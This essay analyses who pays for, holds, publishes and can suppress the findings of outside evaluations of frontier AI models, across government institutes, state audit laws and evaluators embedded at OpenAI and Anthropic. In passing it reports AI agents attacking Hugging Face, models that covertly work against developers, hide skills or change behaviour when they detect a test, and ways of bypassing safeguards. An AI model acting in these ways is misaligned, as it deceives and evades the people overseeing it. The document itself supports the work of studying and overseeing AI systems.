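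Supporters have a better argument in the timetable, because most of the new duties begin in 2028 or 2029, which gives agencies and verifiers time to prepare. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the state should first check what it can already judge, such as technical expertise and record-keeping, and require validated test methods only once they exist. The shortage also matters less for Illinois if its audits mainly cover compliance, because audit firms already know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures.

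The argument over legal protection has changed California's law. The first version of SB 813 might have shielded developers of certified models in civil cases, according to a summary in Legiplex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) named the advocacy group Fathom as the source of a later version. In the law as passed, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a jury can consider the audit and still find the developer liable.

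Connecticut's version deserves more suspicion, because the developer can choose a verifier that proposed its own definition of acceptable risk and then present the result to a jury. The exceptions for recklessness and deceit limit the abuse, and the state can still bring its own case. The advantage to developers may also be smaller than it looks, because American courts already generally let negligence defendants show that they followed industry standards. The legal benefit in a voluntary scheme is therefore hard to set. A large benefit would let developers use a certificate to shield themselves from liability, while a small one would give them little reason to seek designated verifiers, since they can already hire evaluators on their own terms.

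## Evaluators engaged by the developers themselves

Developers also bring in outside evaluators when no law requires it. The developer picks the evaluator and decides what the evaluator may see and publish, usually in a contract that stays private. Sometimes the evaluator funds its own work and sometimes the developer pays it a fee, but Kalkar and colleagues argue that the developer controls the terms in both cases.

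Governments have a stake in these private arrangements because officials use the results. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI agents, investigated a serious incident at OpenAI in August 2026, and in September its president testified about attacks by AI agents to a US Senate subcommittee. The chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, has also testified in the Senate. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government page, argues that regulators need clear reports from evaluators to assess risks and compare systems. Some laboratories work for both developers and public bodies. SecureBio, for example, has tested models for OpenAI and worked for NIST and the European Commission.

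### Six days at OpenAI

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI then let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigate on its premises.

The original plan gave the researchers two days, but this grew to six days over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The researchers noticed gaps in the transcripts they had received and told OpenAI. The company supplied a more complete set only on the last visit, so they would have left without it under the original plan.

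The three evaluators spent six days on site, far too little time to read all the material. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission in the report that they "had to heavily delegate" their analysis to AI agents with much worse judgement than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that these agents often missed key details or were wrong or overconfident. The report is therefore probably more reliable on the transcripts that a person read than on how common a behaviour was across the whole set.

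OpenAI removed non-public information from the report before publication. METR and Redwood also revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. By their account, the editing cost readers no other material that mattered to what they had concluded. They still endorsed the report, and they spoke well of the access they had by the end.

The evaluators also disclosed that they had worried a harsh process might deter developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents, and that this worry had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. This is more troubling than the redactions themselves. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, so the pressure came from OpenAI's freedom to keep evaluators out the next time, not from a fee.

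OpenAI later fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the investigation. The commentator Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, wrote that the ostensible reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside collaboration on safety. He thought the firings, justified or not, could discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

### The promises of September 2026

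On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise that day. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon endorsed "editorial independence".

Six days later Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment (whether they act as their developers intend) and test their safeguards. Its staff should also be able to watch models in training, follow the company's decisions and check whether it keeps its safety commitments.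 Checking those commitments would be new for most outside evaluators, who usually see a model and little of the company that built it.

Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, far more than the Commission set aside for all six of its contracts. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic also plans to use other evaluators, and Accenture will work for other developers.

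Anthropic pays Accenture directly but says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Stanciuc (2026) made this contradiction the subject of her report, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic argues that the work is too urgent to wait for a better system. That is reasonable for a first contract, but it gives the company no deadline for finding a better system.

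More than 100 AI researchers published a letter on the day of the announcement, and the number of signatories later passed 200. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reported that the signatories want evaluators that no frontier developer owns or governs, that have no other significant business with one, and that accept no reward tied to their findings. Accenture may have difficulty meeting the second condition, because much of its revenue comes from helping businesses and governments deploy AI. If many of its clients use Claude, Anthropic's model, a damaging report on Claude could hurt Accenture's own sales.

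METR was also in talks to take part at Anthropic, using its own funds. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has nonetheless questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

### Who approves the report

Evaluators had few rights over pre-release findings before these promises. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI said evaluators could publish freely if they tested a released model on their own. Results from testing before release fell under a non-disclosure agreement or needed OpenAI's approval. OpenAI could include excerpts in its own safety reports, but it had the final say on their content.

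OpenAI took a more generous position in September 2026. It said that evaluators should control their findings and that both sides should agree on scope and access before testing. Developers could still protect sensitive information, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they would get time to fix problems before publication. A short delay is sensible if a report describes a flaw in a safeguard that anyone could exploit. Cases are harder when a trade secret is also the evidence. For example, a reader may need to know how a training method works to judge whether it encourages a model to deceive.

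The private negotiations were tougher than the public statements. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict editorial control. One fear was that embedded evaluators would carry secrets to a rival. Proposed remedies included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If the second rule applied to whole firms, it would conflict with Accenture's plan to work for several developers.

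By 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently moved on. Both companies then described their positions to Reuters:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of reports | None for evaluators it has worked with before; it may comment on and approve reports from new ones | It does not seek approval of the full text |
| Confidential information | Not specified in its reply | It redacts this as standard practice |
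| Telling readers that something is missing | Not specified in its reply | Evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions |

A right to approve a report is effectively a veto. If Faculty counts as a new evaluator, Anthropic would have that right over its first embedded team's reports. Reuters also saw a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are common in the technology industry, but in AI evaluation nearly everything an evaluator learns before a release may be confidential. On 15 October Anthropic promised "enough access to meaningfully evaluate risks", which Kalkar and colleagues criticise as vague.

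### Four assessors and their terms

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Depending on the assignment, the organisations may see unfinished models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and internal documents, and may talk to the researchers responsible.

| Organisation | What it will examine | An important limit |
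|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the employees it may speak to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward); perhaps later its monitoring systems | One training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
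| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Goodfire's work looks more like a service to OpenAI than an independent assessment, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns. According to press reports that Zvi cites, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

Apollo has released the most detail on its terms. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports, one on training and one on evaluations, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to describe its working conditions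 "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential.

The rules on conversations are stricter. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can prove it independently, for example from the system's records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers would not necessarily learn what OpenAI had declined to confirm.

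According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if employees who are not on the approved list approach Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can ask to speak to more people, but an employee who wants to report a problem quietly would have little reason to approach Apollo.

OpenAI can also withhold material from Apollo if supplying it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or threaten intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI has promised not to withhold data just because it is unfavourable. Outsiders can hardly check that promise, because a document can be both unfavourable and commercially valuable.

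These terms fall short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that nobody gets access to OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, ideally with the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. The three researchers it had fired also saw the programme as a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors had to bargain over small improvements in access when Altman had already publicly promised access.

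OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce, for example, starts its pilot with six weeks on site and intends to return for about eight more in early 2027 with broader access.

### Fast access on the developer's terms

The strongest argument for inviting evaluators is that the developer can give them access quickly. METR and Redwood published their report the month after the Hugging Face attack, without a tender or a formal decision. They could also study what the agents did during the incident. A public institute that receives only a finished model has to try to recreate such behaviour in a test and may not succeed.

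Embedded evaluators can also investigate why a model behaves as it does. The British and American institutes mostly test how a model behaves, whereas Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's training encouraged that behaviour. The European Commission could demand similar access for the experts it appoints.

Having evaluators work in a controlled room at the company also improves security, because nobody has to send valuable model weights or dangerous transcripts to another building. But the evaluators may have to leave their evidence behind, and would then need the developer's permission to look at it again if they later doubted a result.

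The main objection is that these evaluators depend on the developers, and the best evidence for it is METR's own account of how it edited its report. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company and co-wrote the paper by Kalkar and colleagues, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The pressure is hard to detect from outside because it can work without any threat from the developer. If an evaluator softens a sentence in order to be invited back, readers see no redaction.

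The evidence for selective disclosure is more mixed. The investigators received the complete transcripts from OpenAI late, and the reason may have been caution, disorganisation or an attempt to hide something. OpenAI let them publish a report on one of its most serious failures, but the attack was already public knowledge and silence would have harmed the company. A routine assessment of an unreleased model is a harder test of OpenAI's openness, because outsiders would not know what was missing.

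An evaluator working under poor conditions can refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its past evaluations, states that Apollo "declined to provide any formal assessment" of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Apollo may face a similar choice at OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported on 4 December that researchers at Nightingale think the access limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. A plain report of that outcome would still be useful to a regulator, as long as nobody presents it as a pass.

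### Public rules for private evaluators

European regulators already depend on evaluators whom developers hire. Under the Code of Practice, a developer of a model with systemic risk agrees to have qualified independent external evaluators test it, in addition to its own tests. The developer may skip external testing only if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

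The developer includes any available external reports in the file it sends the AI Office, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A restrictive contract could therefore keep a report from the regulator as well as the public, at least until the Commission used its legal power to demand information. The Code is stricter about independent research on models already on the market, where a developer may not normally delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings.

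The Code leaves open who counts as qualified and independent, so the AI Office has begun to design a scoring system. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July 2026. Evaluators should know the field of risk and be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence, according to the European Commission's report on the workshop. A strict reading of these criteria would put several current arrangements in doubt. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and Mother Jones reported that OpenAI in many cases approves each member of the teams that assess it. Workshop participants asked for clearer rules for scoring financial and managerial independence.

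On 27 November the European Commission's AI Office asked for proposals on embedded evaluations, ahead of an online workshop in January 2027. Its questions cover much of what evaluators and developers have disputed: which publication rights are reasonable, on what grounds and for how long a developer may delay a report, and how the report should mark what is missing. It also asks how to judge evaluators whose best work is confidential. Strict contracts put evaluators at a disadvantage here, because a laboratory cannot build a reputation on reports it may not publish.

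The American government has left these questions to the companies. The White House accord of September 2026 is one page long and lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures, without explaining how to conduct it. OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But as Zvi pointed out, none of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is an auditor's usual job and roughly what Illinois will require from 2028. The external auditors that the accord's signatories have promised to hire could do this check. Each company can presumably choose its own auditor and agree with it on who will read the report.

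## Who owns the findings and what protects them across the cases

The arrangements in the earlier sections differ in who pays, who tests, who signs, who holds the full findings, who publishes them and who blocks their publication. In the table, "unknown" means no public document settles the point.

| Arrangement | Pays | Tests | Signs | Holds the full findings | May publish | May block publication |
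|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Commission | Contracted laboratories, appointed experts or its own staff | Commission | Commission, on its standard terms | Commission | Commission; a developer can claim confidentiality, but the Commission can overrule it |
| United Kingdom | The institute's department | Mostly the institute's own staff | The institute | The department | The department | Ministers; developers' rights unknown |
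| United States (CAISI) | Federal government | CAISI, other agencies and contracted laboratories | CAISI | NIST and sometimes other agencies; laboratories' rights unknown | NIST, if the White House allows it | White House officials; developers' rights unknown |
| France (INESIA) | Members and ministries | Members | One or more members | Unknown for joint tests | The members that sign | Unknown |
| Singapore's assurance pilot | Unknown | Specialist companies | Nobody issued an official verdict | Normally the deployer and the tester | The organisers, for general lessons | Normally the deployer, for its own results |
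| Security certification | Vendor | Licensed laboratory | Government office | Vendor, laboratory and government office | Government office, for the certificate and a summary | Vendor, for the full report |
| Designated verifiers in California and Connecticut | Normally the company assessed | Verifier | Verifier | The company and normally the verifier | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
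| Illinois's audits | Developer | Auditor | Auditor | Developer; state officials on request | Developer, which must publish a summary | Nobody, for the summary; unknown for the full report |
| Evaluators engaged by developers | Developer or evaluator | Evaluator | Evaluator | Developer; the evaluator often has only part | Evaluator, within its contract | Developer, at least for confidential material |

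When a public body signs an AI evaluation, that body or its political superiors can normally keep the result secret. Illinois has the only AI scheme in the table that clearly requires something to be published about every assessment, and a developer can meet this requirement with a high-level summary. Many of the unknown entries concern who may block publication, because governments and developers have kept those terms private. As a result, outsiders who notice a missing report often can't tell who stopped it.

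### One finding under four owners

The following example is invented. A specialist laboratory tests an unreleased model with its safeguards off. The model's task is to break into a simulated water company and take control of its pumps, and it succeeds in 3 of 10 runs. The laboratory's report recommends delaying the release.

People can reasonably disagree about what three successes in ten runs show. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent. A model with a true rate of 10 per cent would still succeed three or more times in about 7 per cent of such tests. But if the true rate is 30 per cent, an attacker who can try ten times has a 97 per cent chance of getting in at least once.

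The finding could have any of four owners:

- A ministry paid for the test, and its contract with the laboratory gives it the results.
- The laboratory did the work on a public grant and kept its rights. Its access agreement lets the developer remove confidential information but not block the report.
- The developer hired the laboratory, which may publish only with the developer's consent.
- An independent statutory body ordered the test. By law it must publish a summary within 60 days, and ministers have no say over its reports. No arrangement in the table has quite such a body, though Australia's planned regulator could become one.

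Each cell below gives the outcome, followed by the right that decides it.

| Event | Ministry | Laboratory | Developer | Independent statutory body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer objects | The ministry decides whether to change the report (correct) | The laboratory decides, but must remove secrets (correct) | The report stays private (withhold) | The body hears the developer and decides; a court can review the decision (correct) |
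| A citizen requests the report | The ministry releases whatever no exemption covers (read) | The laboratory can refuse, but the citizen can ask the ministry for any copy it has (hold) | The developer can refuse (withhold) | The summary is public by the deadline; exemptions may cover the rest (publish) |
| A new minister wants it softened | The ministry rewrites or shelves it (correct, withhold) | The minister can end the grant but not change the report (publish) | The minister can only ask, and the developer may gladly agree (correct) | The minister cannot change it (publish) |
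| The laboratory is sold | The ministry keeps the finding, but the buyer may get the laboratory's copy (hold) | The buyer controls the finding and may shelve it (withhold) | The developer keeps the finding, but a rival may now own the laboratory (hold) | The body keeps the finding, and its law can bind the laboratory's staff to secrecy (hold) |

Ownership gives the findings only limited protection against a developer's objections. A developer can ask any owner to correct a mistake or remove a trade secret, and a good procedure would allow both requests. But the developer can also refuse to supply its next model. A ministry or laboratory that wants access next year may therefore concede a point even when the evidence supports its finding. The statutory body can ignore this threat only if its law also lets it demand access.

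A citizen's access to a report depends less on who owns it than on who has a copy and whether freedom of information law covers that body. If the grant required the laboratory to send the ministry its report, a citizen can request the ministry's copy, even though the laboratory still owns the text. If the ministry never asked for a copy, citizens may have no right to see a finding they paid for.

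A minister can soften the report without changing any numbers. For example, "the model failed in most runs" is true of a model that succeeded in 3 of 10, but it would reassure readers. Rewriting the headline is also less risky for an official than altering the score, because the official could call it editing. The ministry could make this harder by setting the main wording before the test, as the British institute did in its draft reports. The laboratory could also ask for a contractual right to publish a correction if the ministry misrepresents its work.

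The sale of a laboratory is most dangerous when the laboratory owns the finding. Neither the developer nor the minister could suppress the report in that case, but a developer could lawfully do so after buying the laboratory. An irrevocable licence for the ministry to publish the report would prevent this. In the other three cases, the laboratory's secrecy duties normally survive a sale of its shares because the company remains a party to its contracts, but the new owner may be a company that the client would never have hired. Meta's stake in Scale AI shows that this risk is real. A client can reduce it with a clause that lets the client recall its material when the laboratory's ownership changes.

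### Leaks and suppression

A finding can reach people who should not have it, or fail to reach people who should. Most protections in use guard against only one of these dangers.

| Protection | Against leaks | Against suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy statute | Strong; it can bind individuals after they change jobs | None, unless the statute also requires disclosure |
| Contract | Moderate; it binds only the parties, often after the damage | Strong if it gives the laboratory a right to publish, which few contracts seem to do |
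| Exemption from disclosure | Lets a public body refuse requests but does not stop theft | None; it makes withholding easier |
| Technical security | Strong against outsiders and accidents, weaker against insiders | None, and it can make matters worse if only one party has the keys |
| Duty to publish | None; careless publication is itself a leak | Strong, if the duty specifies the content and the date |

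A rule against leaks can make it easier to suppress findings. A contract may require a laboratory to destroy its transcripts when the work ends, which leaves fewer copies to steal but also leaves the client with the only evidence, so nobody else can check whether a softened report matches the test. Need-to-know lists have a similar effect, because a minister who wants to shelve a report has fewer people to persuade. A duty to publish everything would make suppression harder, but it would also release working attacks and ruin the test questions.

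The American government offers a recent example of suppression without a leak. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI in June 2026 to halt its public model assessments. Testing continued internally. It also reports that the White House told CAISI to take down its announcement of new agreements with three developers, which suggests that officials were controlling more than dangerous technical detail. The pressure does not seem to have come from the whole industry, because OpenAI had talked to officials about preserving CAISI's power.

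By November CAISI had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). The centre still belonged to NIST, so a standards agency can keep formal ownership while others decide what it may publish.

Setting separate disclosure rules for each part of a finding removes much of the conflict. A government can keep test items and transcripts secret and still be required to publish the score, the test conditions and a note of what it withheld. The tiered scheme for private verifiers applies the same idea to more audiences. A second public body could hold a sealed copy of the transcripts, so that disputes over wording do not depend on the tester's memory.

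Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that developers could have to register some of their own safety tests in advance. Extending registration to outside laboratories and institutes would be an easy way to guard against suppression, because people could see that a result was missing even if nobody could read it. They also propose that a public body negotiate model access on behalf of outside evaluators. Officials would then see the contract terms, including any secrecy clause, before there was a finding to dispute. This would also help small laboratories, which they say may feel pressured to accept exploitative contracts when their legal liability is unclear.

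### What the RUSI study recommends

The most detailed work on leaks is *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. It draws on three workshops and further consultations, which involved 39 experts in all. Google supported the project. The study covers outside evaluators' access to closed models but not access by government regulators, so it applies more directly to a contracted laboratory than to a ministry institute.

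The paper distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals or permission to fine-tune the model. White-box access includes the weights, architecture and training data. More access makes better testing possible, but it usually also means a leak would do more damage.

Their access-risk matrix rates what could go wrong with each kind of access. A high rating means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, medium that it makes the threat meaningfully easier, and low that it contributes only indirectly. These are some of the ratings, with a dash where the authors gave none:

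| Kind of access | Theft of the model | Reconstruction of its capabilities | Manipulation of the model | Bypass of safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
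| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

The full matrix also covers weaponisation, stolen credentials and access that continues after it should have ended. Hurel and colleagues regard permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. They place evaluation data and results among the least dangerous overall, yet rate their accidental exposure as a high risk. An unlocked folder or a careless recipient is enough to cause it. In one of the study's examples, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the full weights then appeared on a public file-sharing network.

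The ratings are expert judgements, meant to be indicative. Companies disclose few incidents, so some threats remain hypothetical. Developers know the most about past breaches, but they also have an interest in strict limits on access. That is a reason to want data on real incidents before a government turns the matrix into rules.

The study matches each threat with technical, procedural and contractual controls. They include secure computing environments, passwords that expire, policies for storing transcripts, and destroying data after the work. They also include legal protection for good-faith research and a duty to tell the developer about a dangerous capability within a set number of hours. None of them gives an evaluator the right to publish or requires anyone to tell a government. The laboratory in the invented example could follow every control, report its 3 successes in 10 to the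 developer and destroy the transcripts, and there would be no record of the finding outside the company.

That omission is understandable in a study of security, but a government that copied the controls into its contracts would have to add its own protection against suppression of the findings.

RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a summary of the recommendations, begins with the advice that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. The study itself groups its proposals into three tasks:

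- Developers, evaluators and governments should agree on common terms for levels of access and match each kind of test to the access it needs.
- They should develop shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending access. Evaluators would ask for no more than the test requires, and cybersecurity specialists would help write the rules.
- They should collect evidence on real incidents, share it across the industry and revise the matrix regularly.

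Common terms are probably the easiest to achieve and would help governments directly. A ministry could write "white-box access for three weeks" into an agreement and know that the developer understood it the same way. Sharing incidents is harder, because a developer that admits a breach may help its competitors. The authors cite a precedent in the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, through which technology companies coordinate action against terrorist material.

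### When governments share a laboratory

SecureBio writes biological tests for both NIST and the European Commission. The order in Federal Compass' *Commerce Award* is too small for NIST to expect exclusive service. The overlap also benefits both clients, because neither has to pay to develop the expertise from scratch, and a laboratory with two government clients can more easily resist pressure from either.

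The first difficulty is that SecureBio may learn something under one contract that it cannot share under another. Suppose its American work revealed that a model gives usable help with one step in making a pathogen. Secrecy terms or classification could stop SecureBio from telling the Commission, even if the same staff were about to assess the same model under the European contract. The staff would have to either ignore what they knew, which would make the European test worse, or quietly use it to decide what to test, which might break their promise to NIST. A contract clause could solve this by letting the laboratory warn other named governments of a grave danger. Outsiders do not know whether SecureBio's contracts contain one.

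Ownership of the questions can also become complicated. A virologist might write a question for NIST, improve it a year later for the Commission and use a third version for a developer. The Commission's standard terms would give the Union only the new part, and outsiders cannot tell who owns the original without seeing the American contract. SecureBio would need a record of where each question came from, and each government would need to know which of its "private" questions exist in other versions elsewhere.

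A shared laboratory also concentrates the risk of a leak, because one stolen password could expose several clients' tests. If a developer gives every government access to a new model in the same fortnight, SecureBio's clients may also all want the same few experts at once, and the smaller client, or the one with the weaker contract, would probably have to wait.

Hiring more laboratories, as NIST did when it also chose Signature Science, only partly helps, because two companies can recruit from the same university departments and write similar questions. A government that wants an independent check should have its own staff write some of the tests, or hire people who have not worked on the other tests. It could also give each laboratory slightly different versions of its secret questions, so that the wording of a leaked question would reveal which laboratory it came from.

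The people who advise governments on these choices belong to the same small field. One co-author of the Oxford Martin paper by Thurnherr and colleagues leads SecureBio's AI team, and another advises Apollo Research. The paper recommends public funding for outside groups to write some biological tests, and SecureBio could benefit from that funding. It discloses its authors' employers, and the advice may well be right. A ministry should still ask for a second opinion from someone who won't bid for the work.

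### Is ownership the central decision?

A government that controls a finding can warn the public, brief its ministers and compare models without depending on someone else's willingness to share. This is the argument for treating ownership as the central decision in designing an evaluation system, though a case can also be made for access, funding, legal powers or competence.

Stein and colleagues support the claims about access and competence. They studied nine evaluation regimes in other industries and recommend that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. Their reasons include high risk, sensitive information and the high cost of checking developers' claims. Private firms under public oversight may be more efficient at black-box tests and at audits of governance and security, which other industries already know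 how to do. An earlier version of the study, *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), called their reasoning a three-step logic.

The public bodies would need extensive access to models and facilities. In a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union, they might also need hundreds of employees for evaluations, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. These recommendations do not depend directly on who owns the results, but control over what testers learn is still somewhat relevant because sensitive information is one reason for public testing. The comparison with other industries is also limited, because new AI models replace old ones every few months, much faster than reactors are replaced.

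The criteria in the Oxford Martin paper are a more detailed test. Its authors speak of nine criteria for choosing who should write an evaluation but set out eight under separate headings:

| Criterion | What it means | Claim it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| Skills in the field of risk | Rare knowledge, for example of virology | Competence |
| Sensitive information | Whether the work needs classified material and security clearances | Legal powers, ownership |
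| Urgency | Whether harm could come soon and no good test exists | Competence, funding |
| Incentives to prevent the risk | Whether the author of the test gains from a favourable result | Funding |
| Access to the model | How deeply the author needs to see into it | Access |
| Cost | Experts, data and computing | Funding |
| Skills in the method | Prompting, elicitation and knowledge of how models work | Competence |
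| Verifiability and documentation | Whether a public body can check that the test works | Competence, ownership |

A public body first identifies who can write the test, then looks for speed and independence among those candidates. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the body has to consider whether it could detect a bad test and how long that would take. A ministry might accept a developer's chemistry quiz, because any chemist can check the answers, but refuse the same developer's deception test, because a flaw could stay hidden for months.

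Ownership is not one of the eight criteria and, by the matching in the table, supports only two of them. This is weaker evidence against the importance of ownership than it may seem, because the paper is about who should write tests, and control of the results is a later decision. The two studies are also not independent, since the Oxford Martin paper adapts the framework of Stein and colleagues and the two papers share three authors.

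**Legal powers.** Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six systems of AI governance and rated the FDA, the American regulator of medical devices, as strong on accountability. His test is whether someone can see what a company does, make it explain itself and impose consequences. The FDA can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation, while a voluntary institute has to rely on persuasion. But the FDA also publishes summaries of its decisions and a database of harmful incidents, so the example supports publication rights as well as enforcement powers. Rost made all the ratings himself and offers the patterns as hypotheses. He also notes that his comparison cannot separate the effect of having mature institutions from the effect of supervising simpler systems.

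CAISI has about $15 million this year, according to Transformer, part of it from a loan. If it had 200 employees, a low reading of "hundreds", that would be $75,000 each, with nothing left for computers. A draft bill would authorise $100 million, but a House rule currently limits the increase to a total of $20 million. Transformer doubts that even British levels of funding would give CAISI enough authority, since no agency or developer has a legal duty to listen to it.

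**Competence.** A poor evaluator can badly misjudge a model's abilities. The model that succeeded in 3 of 10 runs might have succeeded in 8 with better prompts, or in none with worse ones. Developers can also train a model to hide a skill during tests, and Rost points to recent models that detect an evaluation and change their behaviour. A right to publish is of little use if the laboratory found nothing, and publishing a falsely reassuring result can do harm.

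These claims concern different steps in one process. In an example with invented numbers, a public institute has a 0.9 probability of getting access to a dangerous model in time and a 0.5 probability of then finding the danger. The finding has a 0.8 probability of reaching someone with the power to act, and that person has a 0.3 probability of acting. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, so the chance of a response is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.3, or about 11 per cent. Raising the probability of action from 0.3 to 0.4 increases the total to about 14 per cent, while raising the probability of access by the same amount, from 0.9 to 1.0, increases it only to about 12 per cent.

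The most valuable reform therefore usually fixes the weakest link, which varies by country. In Britain in September 2026, the weakest link was access. In Washington that summer, CAISI still had models to test and skilled people to test them, but officials had stopped its public reports and others made the decisions. On this evidence, ownership cannot be the central decision everywhere. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that, once a competent evaluator has found something, the rights to hold and publish the finding largely determine who learns of it. These rights need separate protection, because formal ownership did not keep CAISI's reports public.

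Better evidence could settle more of the argument:

| Claim | What would favour it | Nearest evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Bodies with similar access, money and skill publish different shares of their unwelcome findings, in line with their rights to publish | CAISI kept testing after officials told it to halt its public reports |
| Access | Institutes find far fewer serious faults after losing early access, whatever their rights over the results | The British institute missed Mythos 5.1, but nobody has counted what it failed to find |
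| Funding | A larger budget on unchanged terms leads to more faults found before release | Developers' safety reports credit the richer British institute with more findings than CAISI, though secrecy could also explain this |
| Legal powers | Developers repair more faults where an authority can order it, even if the findings stay secret | Medical devices offer a precedent, but nobody has reported an evaluation under the EU's powers |
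| Competence | Teams with equal access to the same model get different results, and the more skilled teams find more | Joint tests by several institutes mostly pool skills instead of comparing them |

The claim about competence would be the easiest to test. Two institutes could download the same open-weight model without a developer's permission, test it separately, seal their results and then compare them. The claim about ownership is harder to test because governments seldom change publication rights without changing other things too. CAISI's pause, for example, coincided with a new executive order and a struggle over which agency should be in charge. Even a simple comparison of its reports before and after June 2026 would need a list of the evaluations it completed in each period, and NIST has published only a running total. A public register listing only the date of each completed evaluation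 would show how many never led to a report.
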